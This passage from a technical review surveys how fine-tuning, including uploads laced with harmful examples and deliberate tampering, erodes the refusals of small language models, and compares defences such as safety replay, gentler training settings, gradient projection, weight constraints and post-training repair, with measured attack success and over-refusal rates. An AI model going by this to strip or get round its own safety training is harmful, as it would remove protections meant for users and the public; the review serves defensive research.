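The same recipe did not help Pythia 2.8B, the only model under 4 billion parameters whose replies were compared in this way. A win rate of 50% means no change, and Pythia's was 52.8% on harmful requests, 47.0% on a test of helpful and harmless dialogue, and 44.5% on the task itself. These win rates measure which reply GPT-4 preferred, so they don't show how often the model refused.

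The percentage of safety examples can be measured against the final mixture or against the task data alone. With 10,000 task examples, a 3% share of the final mixture requires about 309 safety examples, because the total must be 10,000 / 0.97, or about 10,309. Calculating 3% of the task data instead gives 300. The difference is trivial at 3%, but at 10% the counts are about 1,111 and 1,000.

### Replaying the model's own refusals

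People who fine-tune a model usually lack the developer's original safety data, so *GR-SAP*, by Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), has the model write a substitute before fine-tuning. The model generates requests in 38 categories of harm and answers them. The researchers remove near-duplicates and off-topic requests, use a moderation model to find unsafe answers, and have the model replace those with refusals.

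The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, with safety data making up 10% of each mixture. The table shows the average share of harmful replies. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, from which the researchers kept only answers labelled safe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
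| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much more harmful. Fang and colleagues blame noisy data. Another likely reason is that an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, and training on such answers teaches the model to engage with dangerous questions.

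Repairing the unsafe answers reduced harmful replies much more than replay alone. When the safety data contained the model's own unedited answers, Llama 3's harmful replies averaged 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.3% with no safety data. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the average to 5.0%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.6%. However, the same moderation model flagged answers for rewriting and scored the final results, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

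Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun task and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. The study did not test over-refusal. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, and an adapter can reuse the data for later tasks.

Raising the replay share from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's harmful replies on the hardest test from 0.9% to 8.1% after mathematics training. The trade-off theorem described earlier doesn't predict this increase, since its upper limit on lost safety shrinks as safety data gets more weight. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much extra data makes the model worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse. The rewritten answers may also have run out, leaving a larger share of easy examples.

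All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a separate study of models with 1 to 2 billion, replay increased harm, so anyone who uses replay on a model that small should compare the result with a model trained without it.

### Choosing examples that don't cause over-refusal

Li and colleagues built LIS, a set of 2,400 examples, to teach a model what to refuse and what to answer. Half are harmful requests with safe answers, and the rest are harmless requests that look harmful, with useful answers.

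To choose the harmful requests, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic such as financial fraud. They scored each feature by how much more often it responds to safety data than to ordinary instructions:

score = ln[p_safety / (1 − p_safety)] − ln[p_general / (1 − p_general)]

A feature that responds to 20% of safety prompts and 1% of ordinary ones scores about 3.2. Every feature that scores above zero counts as safety-related. A program then repeatedly picks the request that adds the most new safety features per word, which favours short requests that involve several risks.

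With 1,200 examples from the same source, a Llama 3.1 8B model gave unsafe replies to 10.0% of jailbreaks in one test when this method was used, compared with 19.7% for random selection. The next table shows the effect of mixing harmful and harmless requests. Both columns are averages over several tests, and higher is better.

| Safety data | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless lookalikes answered |
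|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 examples | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Harmful requests only, 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only, 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples | 89.3% | 71.5% |

Training only on harmful requests made the model slightly safer, but it still refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which would be a serious problem for a tutoring or medical app. LIS reduced general ability modestly. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it lowered a general knowledge score from 68.4% to 66.9% and a mathematics score from 85.7% to 83.8%.

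The main tests used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that had no safety training. The models were given safety training but were not fine-tuned on another task afterward. LIS is therefore good evidence about what to include in a safety set, but not about how long the effect lasts or how well the set works when mixed into task data.

### Checking the refusals and the prompt template

Someone who adds 309 safety examples to the fine-tuning data can read all of them, and the BeaverTails result is a good reason to do so. They should check that the answer to each harmful request declines without going on to help. A keyword search can't confirm this, because a reply can apologise and then comply. For harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, they should check that the answer is useful.

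Safety examples should also match the task's format. Suppose an app sends every request with the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and expects a structured reply with an "answer" field. If the safety examples lack the system prompt and give refusals as bare sentences, the model may learn to refuse only when the system prompt is missing. The safety examples should instead use the same prompt format as the task examples and put the refusal in the "answer" field. To check this, the person fine-tuning the model can print a few safety and task examples as the training program receives them, compare the two, and make sure the program has not cut off the refusal or excluded it from the loss.

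*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a deliberate exception to using the same prompt template in training and use. Developers fine-tune the model without a safety prompt, which is a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and add one when they deploy it. Fine-tuning with the safety prompt can teach the model to comply with harmful requests despite the prompt. In experiments on chat models such as Llama 2 7B, this method preserved more safety than using the same template throughout.

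The closest evidence from models under 4 billion parameters comes from the distillation study by Budathoki and colleagues. In that study, leaving out the chat markers during training also reduced the damage, but it made the student models worse at following instructions. The safety prompt takes almost no effort to try, but it protects only products whose operators control the prompt.

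## Experiments on training settings, constraints and later repair

Whoever runs a fine-tuning job chooses both the data and how strongly the model learns from it. Gentler training settings need no safety data or special software, so they are the easiest defence to try.

### Gentler training

The three settings that matter most are the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (the number of examples whose gradients are averaged before each weight update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

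Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor choices of training settings. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, its attack success rate was 16.0% with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best settings they found. The best settings also raised its instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. The attack success rates come from a keyword check, but a language-model judge ranked the models in the same order.

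Lower learning rates and larger batches both helped keep the models safe. A large batch averages out differences between individual examples, so the weights change more steadily. Gradient accumulation achieves the same effect on a graphics card with little memory by adding up the gradients of several small batches before each update. With Dolly's roughly 14,400 examples, a batch size of 16 gives 900 updates per epoch, and accumulating four such batches gives 225. Kim and colleagues made up for the slower learning with extra epochs. More accumulation made both Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 1B safer, while their usefulness stayed about the same.

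No single learning rate suits every model. Kim and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 on the 7-billion-parameter model, but none above 0.000002 on the 1-billion-parameter one. At a high rate, attack success stayed high however long they trained, while at a lower rate, extra epochs reduced it from 15.6% to 8.6%. Long runs are not always safe, since attack success on Llama 3.1 8B kept rising over twenty passes through code in the gradient study described earlier.

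The gentler runs all change the weights less. Models whose weights ended up further from the original tended to comply with harmful requests more often, and adding random noise to the weights destroyed safety well before usefulness. Smaller weight changes may explain why LoRA, with an attack success rate of 3.7%, did less damage than full fine-tuning on Dolly.

The table compares models trained on Dolly with ordinary settings, tuned settings and a weight-averaging method. Two of the models have about 3 billion parameters.

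| Model | Requests | Ordinary settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Direct | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Jailbreaks | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Direct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Jailbreaks | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 3B | Direct | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 3B | Jailbreaks | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

The gains on direct requests are large, but jailbreaks still worked on every model at least a third of the time. Tuned settings also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen answered 88.6% of harmless requests with ordinary settings and 80.0% with tuned ones.

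Gentle training hurts performance on some tasks. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found that a task may need a fairly high learning rate and many epochs for a model to learn it well. Vaccine, RepNoise and two defences that act during fine-tuning all weakened under those conditions. The data can matter as much as the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from Orca, another public instruction set, they measured an attack success rate of zero without tuning the settings.

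### Averaging with earlier weights

The averaging method in the table keeps a running average of the weights during training:

average after step t = η × (average after step t − 1) + (1 − η) × (weights at step t)

A larger η gives older weights more influence. On Dolly, an η of 0.25 cut attack success from 16.0% to 2.7% and lowered the instruction score only from 4.46 to 4.33. An η of 0.4 cut attack success to zero but lowered the score to 3.29. Averaging the weights every ten steps instead of every step left attack success at 12.7%.

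The formula doesn't explain these results. If η is 0.25, the original weights' share of the average after ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, or less than one part in a million, so the average should be almost identical to the latest weights. The training code may do something the formula omits, such as pulling the weights towards the original model at every step. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its main set-up and 0.25 in its comparison of η values. Anyone who tries this method should check that their version makes the model safer.

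A simpler alternative is to mix the original weights back in after training. Kim and colleagues found that this also lowered attack success, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. With LoRA it takes one line of code, because halving the scaling constant α gives an equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights. Someone adapting a model can try several mixtures in an afternoon without retraining.

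### Limits on how far the weights move

The simplest penalty on moving the weights did poorly in tests by Kim and colleagues. It adds a term to the task loss equal to λ times the squared distance from the original weights, which is the obvious constraint to try if moving the weights does the damage. On Dolly, attack success fell only to 14.4% and the instruction score dropped to 3.81. On Alpaca, attack success didn't fall at all.

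Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the safety loss. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested it on a Llama 2 7B model they had safety-trained themselves. After training on school mathematics, the penalty reduced attack success from 66.0% to 44.8%. On a programming task, it reduced attack success from 46.4% to 8.7%, but also reduced the share of problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

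Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, penalise some directions and not others. Their safety direction is the same difference that LoX uses, between the weights of the base model and the safety-trained one. The loss is:

task loss + λ × ‖part of the update at right angles to the safety direction‖²

Their reason is that a model's weights can move much farther along the safety direction than along a harmful one before safety fails. In three models, the weights could move 13 to 67 times as far.

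When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on four tasks with 10% harmful data, AsFT lowered the average share of harmful replies from 35.5% to 6.9% and slightly raised accuracy. On Llama 3 8B, with a news-classification task, the share fell from 73.6% to 15.2%. AsFT needs the weights of both the base model and the safety-trained model. A version that instead estimates harmful directions from harmful data was weaker, averaging 9.0% harmful replies on the news task, compared with 3.2% for AsFT.

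It is less clear that AsFT's protection comes from the safety direction itself. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any update is nearly at right angles to any one direction. The cosine with harmful updates averaged 0.0006 for the safety direction and 0.0085 for random directions, both close to zero. The penalty therefore applies to nearly everything the model learns, and AsFT may work largely as a well-tuned limit on total change to the weights. This would fit the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no separate place in the weights.

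*Safety Anchor*, a paper on a rival defence, objects more broadly that harmful training can get around restrictions on a large model's internal weights because the model has so much redundancy. Its method instead constrains the last step of the model's computation.

### Constraints that depend on the example

A fixed penalty restrains the model equally whether an example is a recipe or a request for a weapon. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the penalty to the estimated risk s of each batch, from 0 to 1:

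loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14, so the model learns from it almost normally. At a risk of 0.95, β is 0.86, and training mostly keeps the model's predictions as they were. The risk estimate comes either from a language model that judges replies or from a simple classifier that uses the model's activations before the model replies. The classifier ranked a harmful request as riskier than a harmless one more than 90% of the time.

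In the main test, Goel and colleagues trained five models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to about 97% on all five, while adaptive regularisation kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. Llama 3.2 3B had a rate of 6.7% with either adaptive regularisation or a rival method that used a fixed constraint. Adapting the penalty did help Qwen2.5 3B, where the rate was 9.1%, compared with 14.0% under the fixed constraint.

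A dataset of only harmful examples is an easy case for this method, because the right response is to learn nothing. Harmless data is harder in one respect, since the work on screening showed that thousands of harmless examples can each weaken refusals a little. A risk estimate would rate each of them as safe and relax the penalty, so any remaining protection would come from β_min.

A model can stay safe on most requests but become much less safe on a few, and an average safety score can hide this. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore limits how often safety gets worse, rather than the average safety loss. The paper reports fewer such regressions than with methods that control the average.

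*Antibody* gives suspicious examples less weight in the update. For each example, Nguyen and colleagues compare the probability the model gives to the uploaded answer with the probability it gives to a stock refusal:

r = log[p(uploaded answer) / p(refusal)]

weight = exp(r/τ) / sum of exp(r/τ) over the batch

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ at 1 and a batch of two, an example with an r of 2 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an r of −2 gets 0.02. The weighting works only if the model is still more likely to refuse harmful requests than to comply, so Antibody first gives it safety training much like Booster's.

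When one-fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was school mathematics, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 23.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The preparation alone lowered this to 13.0%, and adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%. Adding a last component, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, lowered it to 1.2%. Mathematical accuracy was also higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

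Antibody did much worse on open-ended instructions, where 24.2% of replies were harmful, twice the rate of a simpler method. Answer length may be one reason. A long answer has a low total probability even when it is harmless, so comparing it with a one-line refusal can make it look suspicious. In their derivation, Nguyen and colleagues assume that answers are of similar length, which is reasonable for classification but not for general instructions.

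### Removing the part of an update that opposes safety

Since a task gradient that points against the safety gradient makes a model less safe, another approach is to cut out the opposing part. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this whenever the two gradients have a negative dot product:

g_user′ = g_user − [(g_user · g_align) / ‖g_align‖²] × g_align

final gradient = g_user′ + ρ × g_align

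Suppose a model has only two weights, with a task gradient of (2, −4) and a safety gradient of (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 − 4 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 2, so the correction is −2/2 = −1 times (1, 1), or (−1, −1). Subtracting this from the task gradient gives (3, −3), which has a dot product of zero with the safety gradient.

With a step size of 0.01, the original update would have raised the safety loss by about 0.02, while the corrected one leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. Adding the safety gradient with ρ at 1 gives (4, −2), which lowers the safety loss by 0.02. The task loss still falls by about 0.16, compared with 0.20 under the original update.

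Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on a sentiment task with 5% to 25% harmful data. The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning. The safety prompt, a technique from Lyu and colleagues, is a safety instruction added only after training.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% |
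| Safety prompt added later | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

With little harmful data, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad and is much simpler. SafeGrad's advantage is that it kept working as the share of harmful data rose, and task accuracy fell by less than one point. It also did well on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The projection is probably not the main reason for this. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full set of next-token probabilities on harmful requests, rather than only the words of a refusal. With ten safety examples, models trained this way gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for models trained with the same projection and ordinary refusal training. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the conflicts between safety and task gradients, likewise found that a single example was enough to locate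 the safety gradient.

Matching those probabilities requires a second copy of the model in memory. Yi and colleagues measured resource use as memory multiplied by time. By that measure, SafeGrad used nearly four times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and the version with ordinary refusal training used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

On harmless data, the average measured conflict was zero or slightly positive, so the projection would seldom do much. There is good evidence for using SafeGrad when a host receives contaminated uploads, but these experiments don't show that it prevents the slow damage from harmless training.

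### Lessons from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the old task and compared six continual learning methods.

A-GEM uses the same projection as SafeGrad but doesn't add the safety gradient afterward. On clean data, it kept the attack success rate below 2% on all three tasks. When 10% of the data was harmful, the rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, which is more evidence that projection alone is not enough.

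Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples together with the raw scores the original model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it penalises any departure from them:

task loss + λ × ‖current scores − stored scores‖²

Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal representation of the customer's data close to what it was before training, and needs no safety examples. Lisa, a defence from 2024, alternates between training on customer data and on safety data, and penalises how far the weights move. The next table shows attack success on Llama 2 7B after training on school mathematics with different shares of harmful data. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests when 10% of the data was harmful.

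| Method | Clean | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

DER was the most reliable method, though it made the model refuse about one in seven harmless requests. It needs little safety data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

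LwF's result at 10% is suspicious because its attack success rates on all three tasks match those for clean data to the decimal, which could be a copying error. LwF collapsed at 20%, so it is a poor choice for a host whether or not the 10% result is correct.

The study also covers Gemma 2 2B, one of the few models of this size with results for several defences. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics task, attack success was 78.8% and the model solved 30.4% of problems. DER reduced attack success to 4.0%, and the model solved 32.6% of problems. With LwF, attack success was 11.1% and the model solved 28.2%. Lisa had the lowest attack success, at 0.6%, but the model solved only 21.0% of problems. DER's result is encouraging for small models, but Alssum and colleagues did this model's safety training themselves, so it may behave differently from Google's chat version.

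Lisa's results vary so much between studies that a single paper's ranking can settle little. Four studies tested it on the same sentiment task with 10% harmful data, and 5.6%, 6.6%, 26.8% and 64.8% of replies were harmful. Three of them used versions of Llama 2 7B. They differed in the original safety training, the harmful examples, the judge and the training settings. In the study with the highest figure, by Huang and colleagues, Lisa also stopped the model from learning when there was little data. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 33.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

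### Repairing a model after training

Repair is attractive to a host because it can be applied to any finished model, whatever happened during training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it, so a repair might bring it back. Three simpler methods have had mixed results.

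According to *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), Safe LoRA projects the LoRA update in selected layers onto a subspace associated with safety, which removes the part of the update outside that subspace. This is similar to AsFT, but Safe LoRA makes one abrupt correction at the end. In Yang and colleagues' tests on news classification, 4.2% of replies were harmful with Safe LoRA when 15% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, rising to 20.0% of replies when 20% of the data was harmful. Safe LoRA also lowered accuracy by about two points on average.

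On the sentiment task, Yang and colleagues found that Safe LoRA cut harmful replies from 48.0% to 11.2%. Alssum and colleagues found almost no benefit on that task, with attack success falling from 78.3% to 72.4%. The starting models may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues repaired Meta's chat model, which had extensive safety training, while Alssum and colleagues used a model they had safety-trained themselves on 10,000 examples. Weaker safety training may not leave a clear enough direction in the weights for Safe LoRA to project onto.

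Antidote removes weights instead. Huang and colleagues, the team behind Vaccine and Booster, run harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and score each weight:

importance = |weight| × size of the input it multiplies

Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, by default the top 20%. Across different shares of harmful data, this lowered the average share of harmful replies from 73.5% to 60.9% and lowered accuracy by about two points. After fine-tuning on clean data, it made almost no difference (52.9% compared with 52.3%). Goel and colleagues also tested Antidote and found attack success of 59% to 64% after repair, which is too high for the repair to be useful. The weights that matter for harmful text probably matter for ordinary text too, so removing enough of them to repair the model would probably ruin it.

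A third method adds a safety vector, which is the change in weights that safety training produces:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + λ × safety vector

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports that earlier work by Bhardwaj and colleagues restored much of a damaged model's safety this way. Alssum and colleagues tested a related merge, MagMax, which keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and task training for each weight. After mathematics training on clean data, MagMax lowered attack success from 66.0% to 16.0%. On the programming task, the merged model solved 14.6% of problems, down from 20.7%.

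When merging LoRA adapters, it is an easy mistake to combine their B and A matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number. The task adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, for an update of 6, and the safety adapter has B = 4 and A = 1, for an update of 4. If λ = 0.5 scales the safety adapter, the merged update should be 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. Merging the B's and A's separately gives (2 + 0.5 × 4) × (3 + 0.5 × 1) = 14. The extra comes from multiplying each adapter's B by the other's A, and neither adapter was trained with those products.

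### A study of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters

Paramkusham's study is the most direct test of these ideas on the smallest models. Paramkusham used LoRA to fine-tune 4-bit copies of TinyLlama 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for healthcare, law and finance, on either clean or perturbed data. Testing every combination with four strategies and three random seeds took 216 runs.

The first strategy was ordinary fine-tuning. The others added a round of DPO afterward, mixed safety text into the training data, or merged in a separately trained safety adapter. Paramkusham put 200 direct harmful requests to each model and scored the replies with a keyword check, after correcting an error in the first version. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

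| Model | Before | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

TinyLlama did not refuse harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so training could not weaken its refusals. In the other two models, Gemma and Llama, attack success rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model, domain and data, but by only 3.3 points on average. The models were also scored on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Gemma lost 10% to 13% of its score after healthcare or finance training, while Llama gained slightly after law or finance training.

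None of the three safety strategies reduced harm in Gemma and Llama. This table gives the average change in attack success relative to ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Gemma and Llama | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| Safety replay | +0.096 | −0.053 |
| Merged safety adapter | +0.013 | −0.041 |

Safety replay did the most damage to Gemma, raising attack success by 0.447 after clean healthcare training. Its results were also erratic, and three finance runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695. The merge barely changed safety but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 0.04. An earlier version, which merged the LoRA matrices separately, had raised attack success by 0.091.

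The choice of safety data, rather than the models' small size, may explain why the safety measures in this study appeared not to work. All three strategies used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferred and rejected replies, in which most of the preferred replies are helpful answers and not refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on this data alone, with no healthcare, law or finance data, attack success rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, so the supposed safety data was training it to comply. TinyLlama had never refused, so even a few refusals were an improvement.

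The replay runs differed from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways too. For law and finance, they used more than four times as much domain data. For healthcare, the domain data was the same, but the replay runs made nearly three times as many updates with batches half the size. Judging by the experiments on training settings, this alone could have made Gemma less safe.

The DPO runs barely tested the method, because the model learned almost nothing from the preference pairs. The loss stayed at about 0.693 (ln 2) throughout, which is its value when the model favours neither reply in a pair more than the reference model does.

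The study also provides little evidence about contaminated data. The perturbed examples contained misleading statements, shuffled answer options and some wrong labels, but no harmful requests with compliant answers. They made little difference to safety, which is useful to know for someone with a messy dataset but isn't evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

With one author, three seeds and no significance tests, the exact averages are uncertain. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at only about 8% on average in the two safety-trained models, so there was also little room for improvement. The results support only a narrower conclusion than the headline, that general preference data is a bad substitute for refusals and that a method intended for safety can make a small model worse. DER's result on Gemma 2 2B, which used actual refusals and the original model's own scores, is a good reason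 to keep testing replay at this size.

### What to try first

Someone fine-tuning a model on harmless data should start with LoRA, a learning rate at the low end of what the task allows, and a large effective batch size, reached through gradient accumulation. They should save a checkpoint after every epoch, test each one for safety and accuracy, and keep the earliest that does the task well enough. If that checkpoint is less safe than the original model, they should next try scaling down the LoRA update, because this needs no further training.

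If neither is enough, the best-supported addition is a small set of real refusals, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on them close to the original model's. Both DER and SafeGrad use this approach, and in each case a few dozen examples helped substantially. It requires more memory or storage, and whoever adapts the model has to watch for over-refusal. A host that expects harmful uploads should use such a penalty from the start, since there is little evidence that gentle settings alone work on contaminated data. Repair is a last resort, and on present evidence it is usually better to discard a damaged model and retrain from the original.

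Little evidence supports this order for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The replay runs varied widely, so using at least two or three seeds is worth the extra time.

Like every defence that depends on whoever runs the training, none of this binds someone who holds the weights.

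## How to check a small model after training

A training recipe doesn't reliably predict how safe a model will be. The same defence has worked on one model and failed on another, and data meant to make a small model safer has made it more harmful. Developers therefore need to measure a model's safety before and after training, with tests that can tell a real change from noise.

### Which tests to run, and who needs them

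The tester first tests the model as it came out of training to get baseline scores, then fine-tunes copies on several harmless tasks and tests each copy, because the damage varies with the task. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) provides seven such tasks, including sentiment classification, school mathematics, dialogue summaries and everyday instructions.

A useful control is to fine-tune another copy of the model on its own answers to the same questions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 1B in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers caused much less damage than fine-tuning on human-written answers, which suggests that the new content, rather than the mechanics of training, caused most of the harm.

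The next check is simulated tampering, in which the tester retrains a copy of the model on harmful data to see how long the safeguards last. This creates a harmful model, so the tester should work on isolated machines that only a few named people can use, and delete the altered weights afterwards. Changes other than fine-tuning are also worth simulating. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging, quantisation and distillation among those that can weaken safety, and note that researchers have rarely tested tamper-resistant models against them.

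If a model is normally quantised or merged before release, it also needs to be tested after each of those steps, because they change the weights after the earlier tests.

| Test | Developer | Adapter | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as trained | Every size released | The starting model | Every model offered for fine-tuning |
| After harmless fine-tuning | Several tasks | Their own task | Each customer's finished model |
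| After simulated tampering | Before publishing weights | Only if publishing weights | Trial uploads containing harmful data |
| After quantisation or merging | Every copy released | The copy that ships | The copy customers use |

At least one fine-tuning provider, OpenAI, seems to check models after training. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting model was less harmful than the original, and the training log listed a safety evaluation. They think OpenAI had added safeguards, but they couldn't see what these were.

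### What to record

Each test should record both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how harmful its answers are, because the two measures can diverge. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama and Mistral, on Dolly and asked both for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner. Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy, while Mistral wrote a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, but a tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90.

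The tester also needs a utility score and an over-refusal score, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests. XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with 200 harmful requests for contrast.

A utility limit guards against the opposite mistake of treating a broken model as a dangerous one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, including multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Afterwards, Qwen models often answered safety questions with a single character too. Llama Guard 3, the moderation model used as the judge, rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from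 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion one.

The same problem can make a defence look better than it is. Safe LoRA, the repair method described earlier, cut the smaller model's rate from 48.7% to as low as 4.5%, but it also made the replies more coherent. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the judge scoring the replies more accurately rather than from the model becoming safer.

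Accuracy on the task would not have revealed the fault, because both Qwen models had become better at the science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies to safety questions:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

To check whether the trained model still writes coherently, a separate language model can measure the perplexity of its output. One paper uses GPT-2 for this. If GPT-2 typically gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores far higher, but repetitive nonsense can still score low, so someone should also read a sample. For a model that will only answer multiple-choice questions, the paper suggests rewriting the safety questions in that format.

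A single general test is a fair but imperfect measure of utility. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell that much in 79% to 89% of cases. Allowing a 20% loss of utility instead of 10% produced noticeably more harmful versions of some models, especially Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so it's worth reporting the worst result under each limit.

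Tampering tests should also measure the effort spent before the safeguard failed. The tester has to define failure beforehand, for instance as a harmful compliance rate above 20% with utility still inside the limit, and then test the model at regular points during retraining. The tester should record examples, steps, computation and money, because they measure different obstacles. A run may process 3,200 examples by repeating the same 800 four times, so the attacker only had to collect 800. The record should cover both the successful run and the whole search for good settings, since an attacker who already knows them can skip the search.

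### Choosing a judge

Keyword matching takes the least compute of any way to score replies, but a single character can make it fail. In the 216-run study of small models, Paramkusham counted a reply as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but". The phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.2 1B often wrote curly ones, so the program missed those refusals and counted them as successful attacks.

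After fine-tuning on legal text, that model's attack success rate appeared to be 70.2%, but it was 10.2% once Paramkusham converted the apostrophes. The same correction lowered the rate before fine-tuning from 13.0% to 8.5%, so the increase after fine-tuning was 1.7 points rather than 57.2. The error was even larger for the safety adapters tested on their own. Correcting it lowered Llama's rate from 98.5% to 10.5% and Gemma's from 99.5% to 24.5%. The first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety as a finding, and the revised version still gives the old figure in a second conclusion that was left in.

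Paramkusham had saved the models' replies, so they could be rescored without rerunning anything. Every tester should save replies too. Reading 20 of the supposed successes would probably have exposed the error at once.

Trained classifiers and general language models acting as judges avoid this particular problem because they assess the whole reply, but they bring others.

| Judge | What it detects | Main weakness |
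|---|---|---|
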